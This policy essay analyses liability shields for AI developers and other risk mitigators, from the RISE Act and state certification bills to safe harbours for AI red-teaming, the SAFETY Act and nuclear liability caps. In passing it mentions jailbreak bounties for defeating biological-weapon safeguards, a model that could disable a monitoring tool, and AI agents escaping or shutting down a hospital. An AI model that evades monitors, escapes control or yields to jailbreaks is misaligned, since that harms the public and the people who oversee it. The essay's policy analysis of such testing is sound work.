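U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, use them to serve clients.

A developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the product's training, testing and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance it gives to people who rate the model's answers during training. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. These requirements are much more demanding than those in the Illinois bill.

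The immunity would override state law. It wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, but it would cover ordinary negligence, because the bill defines "error" to include false or incomplete answers that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm.

Lummis argues that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful AI. Her office (2025) stressed in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that her bill isn't "blanket immunity" and that professionals must still check the AI's work. Courts already treat prescription drugs similarly. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who can better judge whether a drug suits a particular patient.

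This makes sense for mistakes that a professional can catch. A lawyer can look up a court case that an AI cites and find that it doesn't exist. But suppose a dosing tool makes a plausible error in one of every 20,000 prescriptions. A doctor who uses it for 2,000 prescriptions a year will meet the error about once a decade and may not recognise it. Among 10,000 such doctors, there will be about 1,000 errors a year, and the developer is much better placed to find the pattern. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, but the bill would protect it, and a patient whose doctor had been careful might have nobody to sue.

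The immunity extends beyond claims by clients. If an engineer relied on AI to design a dam and a software error caused the dam to collapse, people living downstream apparently couldn't sue the AI developer, even though they never hired the engineer.

The bill would also give developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that discovers a serious new failure mode in its product must update its published documents within 30 days or lose its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. A developer that never discovers the failure mode has nothing to update. Disclosure can also preserve immunity without a repair, provided that leaving the problem unfixed isn't reckless.

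Better documentation would help professionals, and some developers might publish their hidden instructions only in exchange for legal protection. But Congress could require them to publish without offering that protection. The RISE Act mainly makes it cheaper to sell AI to professionals, which could raise productivity and in some cases improve safety, but has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

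The RISE Act would have taken effect on December 1, 2025. It had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and was still in the Senate Commerce Committee that June, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

### California's SB 813

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 813, a bill that would have had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification was voluntary, but it would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except those based on intentional misconduct.

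Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It argues that experts can update their standards faster than a government agency can. Legal protection would give companies a reason to submit to the certifiers' checks.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) strongly criticised the original defence. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and deploys the cars anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

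The committee also worried that deployers would avoid examining certified products, because if they knew of a danger, any resulting harm might look intentional. Certifiers would also compete for customers. If one required a $10 million safeguard and another didn't, a developer could save $10 million by choosing the lenient one and still get the same immunity. The bill relied on certifiers to audit their own independence and barred the attorney general from modifying their plans.

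McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Plaintiffs could overcome it with contrary evidence. The change left developers with far less protection than the original defence, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. A presumption of due care also does little against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the defendant took care.

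McNerney removed even this protection before the full Senate voted. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission to designate certifiers but no presumption in court. TechNet, a trade group, objected that the bill now lacked "clear incentives" for companies to take part.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." Developers don't have to use these organizations. A verifier can charge the company it inspects, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

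Courts already do something close to this. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the Senate committee that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. A jury can give a rigorous audit a lot of weight and a superficial one very little, whereas the 2025 defence would have treated them alike.

### Certification bills in other states

Fathom planned to take the idea to several states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The resulting bills vary greatly in how much protection they give. The table includes the successive versions of the California bill.

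| Measure | Effect of certification in an injury suit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Replaced in April 2025 |
| California SB 813, April 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care | Dropped by January 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Strong presumption against liability | In a House committee in May 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Presumption against liability, with no stated standard for overcoming it | Introduced in March 2026 |
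| Connecticut pilot | Evidence in the company's favour | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813, final version | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Signed in September 2026 |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would protect both the developers and the deployers of a verified system. The protection would cover only the kinds of risk that the verifier is licensed to assess and has assessed. For example, a developer with a certificate only for cybersecurity would not be protected if its chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide.

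To overcome Ohio's presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of several listed wrongs and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, deceiving the verifier and ignoring its instructions, but not ordinary negligence. A developer that carelessly overlooked a danger could therefore escape liability if the verifier had overlooked it too.

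But the list also includes failing to tell the verifier about newly identified risks. Suppose a developer finds a flaw after certification that would cost $2 million to fix and would otherwise cause $10 million in expected harm. Under California's original bill, the developer could stay silent and keep its defence while the certificate lasted, unless its conduct amounted to intentional misconduct. Under Ohio's, it could lose the presumption by staying silent or by refusing a repair that the verifier ordered. Ohio's approach is an improvement, though a developer could still avoid having to report new risks by not looking for them.

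Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, but could first give the verifier a chance to correct the problem. This would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it might also make them reluctant to investigate accidents involving their customers. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

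The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) is similar but doesn't specify what a victim would need to prove to overcome the presumption. Judges would have to decide whether some evidence of carelessness was enough or whether something like Ohio's list applied.

Connecticut has gone further towards putting the idea into practice. Its pilot programme will allow up to five organisations to verify AI models, and companies that pass will get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. Governor Ned Lamont signed a version of it on May 14, with a start date of July 2027, according to the AI auditing firm BABL AI. A second bill replaces that version with similar terms (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

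Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, and Fathom (2026) also counted that step as progress. None of the enacted state laws gave certified developers immunity.

### Does anyone need the immunity?

Supporters of safe harbours have a fair complaint that a developer that wants to be careful can't easily find out what a jury will consider reasonable five years later. Dean Ball argues in his AI policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that American companies already face both strict European regulation and aggressive American litigation. He has proposed protecting companies that meet industry standards, and doubts that juries should decide highly technical questions.

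One reader replied that courts already consider industry standards and that juries should remain free to find them inadequate, because companies have a financial interest in setting them low. Ball also suggests handling more disputes through contracts. But a contract between a developer and its customer can't settle the rights of third parties, who would be most of the victims in a catastrophe.

Giving companies legal certainty through a safe harbour would make sense if regulators knew which precautions would prevent a disaster, but there is little agreement on this for advanced AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent." The groups were arguing against an auditing bill, but their description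 is also a good reason not to let today's auditors decide who can be sued.

Another argument is that developers can't insure against losses in the billions, so the threat of liability may stop them from offering useful products. Vaccine makers refused to supply a vaccine in 1976 because they couldn't get insurance, but AI developers have kept releasing more capable models despite lawsuits and little insurance. If losses eventually drove them away, a legislature could cap their liability, as Congress did for nuclear power. Developers would then still have to pay up to the cap, whereas the Illinois bill would require no payment.

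If legislatures can require outside checks on AI developers, they don't need to remove other people's right to compensation to get companies to accept them. This weakens the best argument for certification, which is that companies would accept checks they would otherwise avoid in exchange for immunity. In Illinois, two leading developers supported mandatory audits without immunity. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

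Legal protection may still be useful where audits remain voluntary, especially for smaller companies. A modest protection, such as making the audit admissible as evidence, does little harm to victims and helps a company more when the audit is good than when it is bad.

### Bessent and the antitrust waiver

The Trump administration opposed immunity in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that Congress should be wary of any request from AI leaders to be exempted from liability. FedScoop first reported the remarks, which appear in Wright (2026), *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*.

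Bessent repeated the point on CNBC, saying that AI labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield." He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

His description fits the Illinois bill that OpenAI had backed in the spring, but not the request that set off that week's argument. In a September 12 essay, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." He wanted the waiver because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or raise prices.

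An antitrust waiver would protect companies from claims that they had conspired against customers or competitors, but not from claims by people injured by an AI system. If two developers discussed how to contain their agents and one agent then shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue.

Bessent also objected that the waiver could let a few companies shape policies that affect everyone. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, accused the companies of using fear of a catastrophe to justify a cartel.

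Their suspicion is more reasonable when developers agree to delay new models than when they warn each other about safety problems. If one developer learns that its model can disable a common monitoring tool, telling its rivals would make their models safer and is unlikely to raise anyone's prices, much like a bank's warning about a software flaw. An agreement to delay new models for six months might give safety researchers valuable time, but it would also protect the companies from competition, and customers would wait longer for better products.

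Amodei identifies a safety measure that liability might discourage, so his request makes a better case for removing liability than the Illinois bill does. It isn't clear that companies need a waiver, though. Wright cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company didn't think a waiver was necessary.

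Companies also have milder remedies, such as asking the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. Under an existing federal law, competitors that register a joint research project can limit their liability to the actual damage they cause, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally recover. Either approach would suit an exchange of safety research better than a joint slowdown, which would probably need the government's explicit approval.

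### Researchers who test other companies' models

A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards can help the developer repair them and help the public judge whether the model is safe. But the work often involves doing things the developer's terms of service forbid. For example, a researcher has to ask a chatbot to help write malicious software to learn whether it will.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that research is discouraged by the risk that companies will suspend researchers' accounts or take legal action against them. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had recently banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from films. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the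 proposed safe harbor.

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, and give people whose accounts it suspends a fair way to appeal.

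The technical commitment may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. It is also harder to design, because a company may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal by their questions alone. Approving users in advance would help, but it could exclude journalists and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

Of all the protections proposed for AI, the legal safe harbour comes closest to removing a liability that discourages a specific safety measure. The researcher reduces risk but gets little of the benefit, like the bank that warns other firms about hackers. The company whose product the researcher is testing gives up its own right to sue. If a researcher testing an AI email assistant extracted a stranger's medical records, the company's promise would not stop the stranger from suing.

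The law on such research is less threatening than it once was, but still unclear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, ruling that people don't violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people looking for security flaws, so it may not cover someone testing whether a model gives racist answers. It also doesn't stop companies from suing.

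Researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it thought most of the problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from copyright law. That makes the companies' own promises more important.

Some companies have made such promises. In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues noted that the scope of these terms was unclear.

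The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a broader commitment. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models. They also agree not to sue those evaluators over their tests or findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data and not endangering public safety. A developer normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

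The code leaves developers considerable control over which evaluators qualify, and it doesn't protect everyone who experiments with a model. But it shows that companies will accept limits on their power to sue researchers. Unlike a state law that shields developers from victims' lawsuits, a promise not to sue researchers does the public almost no harm.

### Tests that produce dangerous material

A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law, which is a serious problem for tests involving sexual images of children. Possessing such images is a federal crime in the United States, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. The law has no general exemption for research. It offers a defence to people with fewer than three images who promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but this is little use to a researcher who needs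 to run hundreds of tests.

Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model will produce adult pornography and, separately, whether it will produce realistic pictures of children. A model that does both is probably dangerous, but these tests can't show whether a safeguard against combining them works. The law strongly discourages the people best able to find a weakness in that safeguard from testing it directly.

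In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised AI developers and child protection groups to test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images. Authorisation is better than a general defence of good faith, which people who collect the images could try to use. It also lets the government require secure storage, prompt deletion and support for staff who see the results.

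Testing whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons raises different legal problems. Federal law allows people to possess dangerous biological agents for "bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose," subject to other rules on handling them, and asking a chatbot about a pathogen isn't possession. The legal risk is greater when researchers share what they learn. Export controls cover some technical information about producing dangerous pathogens, and showing it to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even in an American laboratory.

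The restriction on sharing is less clearly over-deterrence. A researcher who publishes a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model may help the developer fix the flaw, but may also help a terrorist exploit it first. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A safe harbour should therefore protect testing and confidential reporting, but not careless publication.

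Some developers invite selected researchers to run these tests. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably defeated its safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and hacking. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

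Keeping the prompt itself confidential is sensible, but confidentiality also lets the developer decide whether the public learns that the safeguards failed. A researcher could instead send the details to the developer and a government agency, and publish only that the safeguards failed. Legally protecting such reports would help more than another prize, because a developer that wants to hide a failure can decline to offer a prize.

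## What the cases share and how to design a targeted rule

The eight cases range from suits against oil companies over decades of emissions to requests by researchers for a promise that they won't be sued for testing a chatbot. The last column of the table rates the strength of the evidence that liability or its removal changed behavior.

| Case | Who is exposed or protected, and for what | Liability that remains | Who pays the injured | Evidence of changed behaviour |
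|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising seas | Oil companies exposed, for selling fuel and misleading the public | Courts are still deciding | So far, residents and taxpayers | None yet |
| Prescribed burns | Burners protected, for escaped fires | Gross negligence in Florida, negligence in most states | The neighbours themselves, or a state fund in California | Fairly strong |
| Vaccines | Manufacturers protected, for side effects | Bad production and warnings for routine vaccines; wilful misconduct in emergencies | A fund financed by a vaccine tax; a much stingier federal programme in emergencies | Strong for supply in 1976, moderate since |
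| Oil spills | Spillers exposed, for the spill; responders protected, for the clean-up | Strict but usually capped for spillers; gross negligence and injuries for responders | The spiller, then a fund | Weak for responders |
| Cyberattack warnings | Companies protected, for sharing information | Everything to do with the break-in itself | The hacked company, but usually nobody for lost privacy | Weak |
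| Safety studies | Companies exposed, when they study their own products | All of it, with the study as evidence | The company | Moderate for reporting violations, weak for studies |
| Adding AI liability | Developers exposed, for harm their systems do | Negligence or strict liability, depending on the bill | The developer, if it can | None yet |
| Removing AI liability | Developers protected, for disasters or errors; researchers protected, for testing | Recklessness or worse for developers; claims by third parties for researchers | Often nobody | None for developers, anecdotes for researchers |

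The evidence is best for burns and vaccines and thinnest for AI, where some of the proposed changes are largest.

Like the landowner, the mitigators in the table do work that mostly benefits other people.

### Paying for harm but not for benefits

Israel Gilead and Michael Green, in *Positive Externalities and the Economics of Proximate Cause* (2017), use external benefits to explain why courts don't make careless people pay for all the harm their carelessness causes. In their account, limiting liability works as a rough subsidy for activities that also benefit other people.

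The landowner with the brush fire shows how such a subsidy could work. Under full strict liability, the owner didn't burn. If the owner instead owes only a quarter of any damage, burning with the standby crew leaves the owner $500 ahead and burning without it only breaks even, so the owner hires the crew and burns. Any share between 20 and 30 percent has the same effect. Below 20 percent the owner skips the crew, and above 30 percent the owner doesn't burn.

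A court would need to know all the owner's costs to find that range, and sometimes no such range exists. If the burn's benefit to the owner's own land were $13,000 instead of $15,000, the owner would not burn carefully, whatever share of the damage they had to pay.

In *Private Production of Public Goods* (2009), Ariel Porat argues that people who benefit others without being asked should sometimes be able to collect payment from them. If the owner remained strictly liable but could collect the $85,000 that other people gain, a careful burn would leave the owner $78,000 ahead, which is the burn's net value to everyone combined.

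This is the ideal result in theory, but somebody would have to work out which houses a wildfire would have destroyed without the burn. The owner would then have to collect from people who never asked for the burn, some of whom may have opposed it. Lawmakers who want more burning usually reduce liability instead. Reduced liability is a subsidy, but the people who get hurt pay for it rather than the people who benefit.

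The theory also justifies less immunity than industries might like. Nearly every useful business produces some benefits that it can't charge for, so removing liability wherever such benefits exist would abolish most of tort law. Benefits that customers pay for don't justify immunity, because the price already rewards the business for providing them. An AI developer that sells a useful coding tool, for example, has been paid for much of the tool's usefulness.

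### Firms that both create and reduce a risk

*Litigating Catastrophe* argues that private companies "must be shielded from liability" when they are important risk mitigators. But many companies both create and reduce risk. A nuclear power company could contaminate a region, but its electricity slows climate change by replacing coal and gas. An AI developer might train a dangerous model and then use it to find flaws in hospital software.

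Assigning liability or immunity by act is better than assigning it by company, since a law that treats everything a company does alike will therefore be wrong about much of it. For example, a bank can be immune for warning others about hackers and still be liable for letting hackers into its systems.

A useful test is to ask what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing. Without the burn, the dead brush would still have been there and lightning could have ignited it, whereas an AI model that was never built could not have escaped.

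The test can give the wrong answer when a company is reducing a danger it created. If a developer adds a faulty safeguard to a model it has already released, the public may be safer than if the developer had done nothing, but would have been safer still if it had never released the model. Shielding the developer from liability for the safeguard would then help excuse the release. Oil spill law avoids this problem by denying responder immunity to the company that spilled the oil, and a rule for AI could do the same.

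Some acts both create and reduce the same risk, such as growing a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. A legislature could protect from liability the parts of such work that can't start an epidemic, like analysing genetic sequences and warning other laboratories, and leave full liability on growing the virus. This would be more useful than arguing over whether the laboratory is "really" a mitigator.

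Even a pure mitigator can have so much control over a danger that its mistakes matter more than anyone else's. For Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the causes of a catastrophe include the "firemen" who failed to stop it from starting or spreading. A party's role as a mitigator is a reason to check whether liability discourages useful work, but it doesn't settle whether to remove that liability.

### How much carelessness to forgive

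Relaxing the fault standard increases the useful activity and usually increases carelessness too. To compare the two effects, suppose 100 landowners are considering burning. Under a negligence rule, 60 of them burn, all carefully, and each burn is worth $78,000 to society. Under a gross negligence rule, all 100 burn, but 30 do so carelessly.

The 70 careful burns are worth $780,000 more than the original 60, so the gross negligence rule is better unless the average careless burn causes a net loss of more than $26,000. The rule is much better if careless burns are still worth $70,000 each, as in the original example, but much worse if one in 30 destroys a town.

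The shares are invented. A legislature would need to know what share of people the current law keeps from acting and what share the new law would make careless. The studies of burning give a rough idea of the first share and hardly any idea of the second.

Without good figures, lawmakers can still ask whether the protected party has other reasons to be careful. A landowner may, because an escaped fire could reach their own house first. A nursing home has less reason, because it saves money by skimping on infection control and its residents can't easily leave. Grey cites a report by New York's attorney general that immunity during the COVID-19 pandemic may have led nursing homes to make "financially motivated, rather than clinically motivated" decisions. She also warns that immunity can give careless firms an advantage over competitors that spend more on safety.

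A legislature can also keep the negligence standard and make it more predictable. If experts agree that a burn needs a firebreak, a crew and a weather limit, the legislature can define a burner who meets all three requirements as careful. A jury is then less likely to hold a careful burner liable by mistake, and a neighbour can still sue over a missing firebreak.

### Who pays instead

When the law removes a mitigator's liability, the injured person may bear the loss, another party may take it over, or a fund may pay. Moving liability to another party is usually best if that party created the danger and can pay for the damage. For example, a company that spills oil can pay for the harm a contractor causes by cleaning it up carelessly. This option is unavailable when nobody created the danger, as with a lightning storm or a flu virus, and it may fail when the responsible party can't pay. A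 start-up whose AI agent escapes, for instance, may already be bankrupt when responders arrive.

A fund works in more situations, and it can separate what victims receive from what the injurer pays, which a court normally treats as one amount. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that people insure themselves against medical bills and lost wages but not against grief or pain, so a fund that replaces only financial losses gives people roughly the insurance they would have bought. But they value preventing a death at about $9 million, far more than the victim's lost wages.

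Suppose a careless contractor kills someone whose family loses $1 million in income. The fund could charge the contractor $9 million, the value of preventing the death, then pay the family $1 million for its financial loss and keep the remaining $8 million for future claims. Many families would find this insulting, and the New Mexico fire victims who sued for their distress clearly did not think money for their belongings was enough.

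Grey notes that most immunity laws offer the injured nothing in exchange. This is unfair and may be legally risky. In a 1917 case about workers' compensation, the Supreme Court suggested that a legislature could not substantially take away common law rights without a "reasonably just substitute." The Court has never settled the point, but a decent compensation fund would make an immunity easier to defend.

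### Earning protection under the SAFETY Act

Florida protects burners from liability only if they follow certain rules. A federal law that protects sellers of anti-terrorism products sets more conditions, including that they carry insurance. Without that protection, if an airport scanner fails to detect a bomb and the bomber is dead or has no money, the victims will sue the company that sold the scanner for many times what it earned from the sale. A company that expects such lawsuits may choose not to sell scanners.

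Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to deal with that fear. The act covers equipment, services and software. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the homeland security secretary decides which products qualify. The secretary must consider whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody will deploy it without liability protection.

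This last criterion is close to what Grey wants from every industry that asks for immunity, but it doesn't seem to exclude many applicants. HSToday, a homeland security news site, counted more than 1,000 approved products and services in the programme's first 15 years, and called this evidence of its success. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security added the security programme at Rate Field, the Chicago White Sox stadium, to its *Designations* list. The team may have improved its security to qualify, but it would very likely have guarded the stadium anyway.

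The lower of the two levels of protection is called designation. Under it, the seller must buy as much liability insurance as the department requires, and its liability can't exceed that amount. The department can't require more insurance than the seller can get without unreasonably raising the product's price. Courts can't award punitive damages, and they must reduce a victim's award by whatever the victim receives from other sources, such as their own insurance.

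If the scanner company has to carry $50 million of insurance and the bomb does $400 million of damage, the victims can collect at most $50 million from the company, but the insurance should cover that amount. Offshore drillers, by contrast, may owe far more than they had to show they could pay.

At the higher level, called certification, the seller submits its safety analyses and the department reviews the design. Courts then presume that the seller has a complete defence against product liability claims. A victim can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department, so a seller that designed its product carelessly would apparently owe nothing if its application was honest.

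The airport would be protected too, because victims can sue only the seller over the scanner (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson 2026, *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*). The protection lasts five to eight years and is renewable, but the department says anything deployed during that period stays protected for as long as it remains in use. A scanner installed in 2026 could still be protected in 2040, long after bombers had learned to get past it.

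### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman on the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a country music festival, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the festival. Victims alleged that the hotel's poor security let the gunman shoot from his room.

In 2018 MGM filed complaints against more than 1,000 people who had been at the concert, as Fortune (2018) reported. It asked federal judges only to rule that it owed these people no money, because the security firm it had used at the festival was certified under the SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security had certified the firm less than six months before the shooting, according to Claims Journal (2018).

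MGM's argument had two weak points. First, the Act applies only to an "act of terrorism," which it defines by the attacker's methods, not by political motive. A mass shooting might qualify, but the secretary has to decide that it does, and the department said it had made no such determination. Second, the certified firm was guarding the concert, while much of the blame was directed at the hotel. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, said MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle."

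No court decided who was right. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million, according to Fortune's *MGM Resorts Reaches Las Vegas Shooting Settlement, Worth Up to $800 Million* (2019), and later dropped its complaints. *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, published by MGM's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, puts the number of claimants at more than 4,400, so the average payment would be at most about $180,000. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, no other defendant was known to have relied on the Act in court by then.

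An immunity should say which failures it covers, so that a certificate for guards at a concert can't be read to cover a hotel across the road. It also shouldn't depend on an official's decision after the disaster. A seller that can't predict that decision gets little reassurance from the law, and victims may wait years to learn whom they can sue.

### A cap on liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a danger that the protected industry creates. Congress passed it because utilities and reactor suppliers were expected to stay out of nuclear power unless their liability was limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158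 million per reactor.

Together these sources provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge. The owners can't owe more than that for one accident, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above that amount. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Compensation under the Act has worked reasonably well so far, though there has never been a very large accident to test it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says some families returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, but the last lawsuit did not end until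 2003.

The pool does less to deter a careless operator. Suppose one operator's mistake causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the operators in the pool split the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The careless operator pays $100 million for its reactor, the same as a careful operator, which is one cent for each dollar of damage.

Operators have other incentives to prevent accidents. A careless operator would also lose its reactor, and each member of the pool has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But the pool mainly compensates victims, and the United States relies on regulators and the industry's own inspectors for much of the deterrence.

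The cap could also be too low. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Owners would also pay their shares in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take over six years.

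### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies would otherwise have to buy more insurance or bear more risk themselves. A 2002 article in the magazine Regulation counts the cap as part of federal support for the industry that totals tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars over the decades. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a more certain source of money than ordinary lawsuits would.

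Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. The federal Energy Information Administration put it at roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that it was probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

Estimates of the cap's value depend on the probability of a very rare accident. Suppose the worst accident would do $100 billion of damage above the cap. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth $100,000 a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million a year. We can't tell from a few decades of operation which figure is closer.

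The government could charge reactor owners for the cap on their liability, much as Viscusi and Zeckhauser would tax oil drillers for the losses they can't pay. If the subsidy from the cap is tiny, the charge would hardly affect the industry, and if it is large, there is a good case for making the industry pay it. The charge should be lower for safer plants, which would restore some of the incentive for safety that the pool weakens.

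A cap also needs clear definitions, because companies can design around it. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor under the Act, so its owner would owe the pool at most $165.9 million after an accident. The owner of six large reactors would owe up to $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't join the pool. This may be reasonable if small reactors are safer, but the rules are based on reactor size rather than measured safety.

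### When protection should end

Legal Planet (2016) notes that Congress meant the nuclear cap to help a new industry through its early years, not as a permanent subsidy. Congress has since extended it five times, most recently until the end of 2065, and covered reactors keep the protection for as long as they operate.

The cybersecurity law has the opposite problem, since Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time. A term of five to ten years seems sensible for most immunities. Protection tied to an emergency can end with the emergency, as it did in most states that shielded health workers during the pandemic.

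An expiry date is of little use if nobody collects evidence in the meantime. When a law of this kind comes up for renewal, the industry says it is essential, opponents say it is a gift to the industry, and legislators can't tell who is right. A new burning law could require burners to report every burn and every escape. With such records, Yoder could have calculated an escape rate, and the next legislature would know whether the law had led to more burning, more carelessness or both.

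### Would a subsidy or a duty do better?

Before removing liability, a legislature should check that liability is the obstacle. Grey describes two occasions when lawmakers did not. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability within days and hardly investigated whether they needed it. During the pandemic, many states shielded ordinary businesses from suits by people who caught COVID-19. Far fewer suits were filed than expected, and protected businesses did not recover noticeably better than unprotected ones.

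Even when liability is the obstacle, paying the mitigator may be better than shielding it from liability. Legal costs and court errors left the landowner $1,000 short of wanting to burn. A $1,500 grant would make the burn worthwhile, and the owner would still hire the crew because the neighbours could still sue. Even if the full $4,000 of legal costs and court errors is wasted, the burn produces a total gain of $74,000. Without liability, the owner would burn carelessly and the total gain would be only $70,000.

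Immunity is probably popular partly because, unlike a grant, it doesn't have to come out of a budget. It looks free to a legislature because its cost falls on people who haven't been injured yet. Grey reports economists' objection that governments are bad at choosing which industries to subsidize and that lobbyists capture the money. This objection applies just as well to immunity, and voters have a harder time seeing what an immunity costs.

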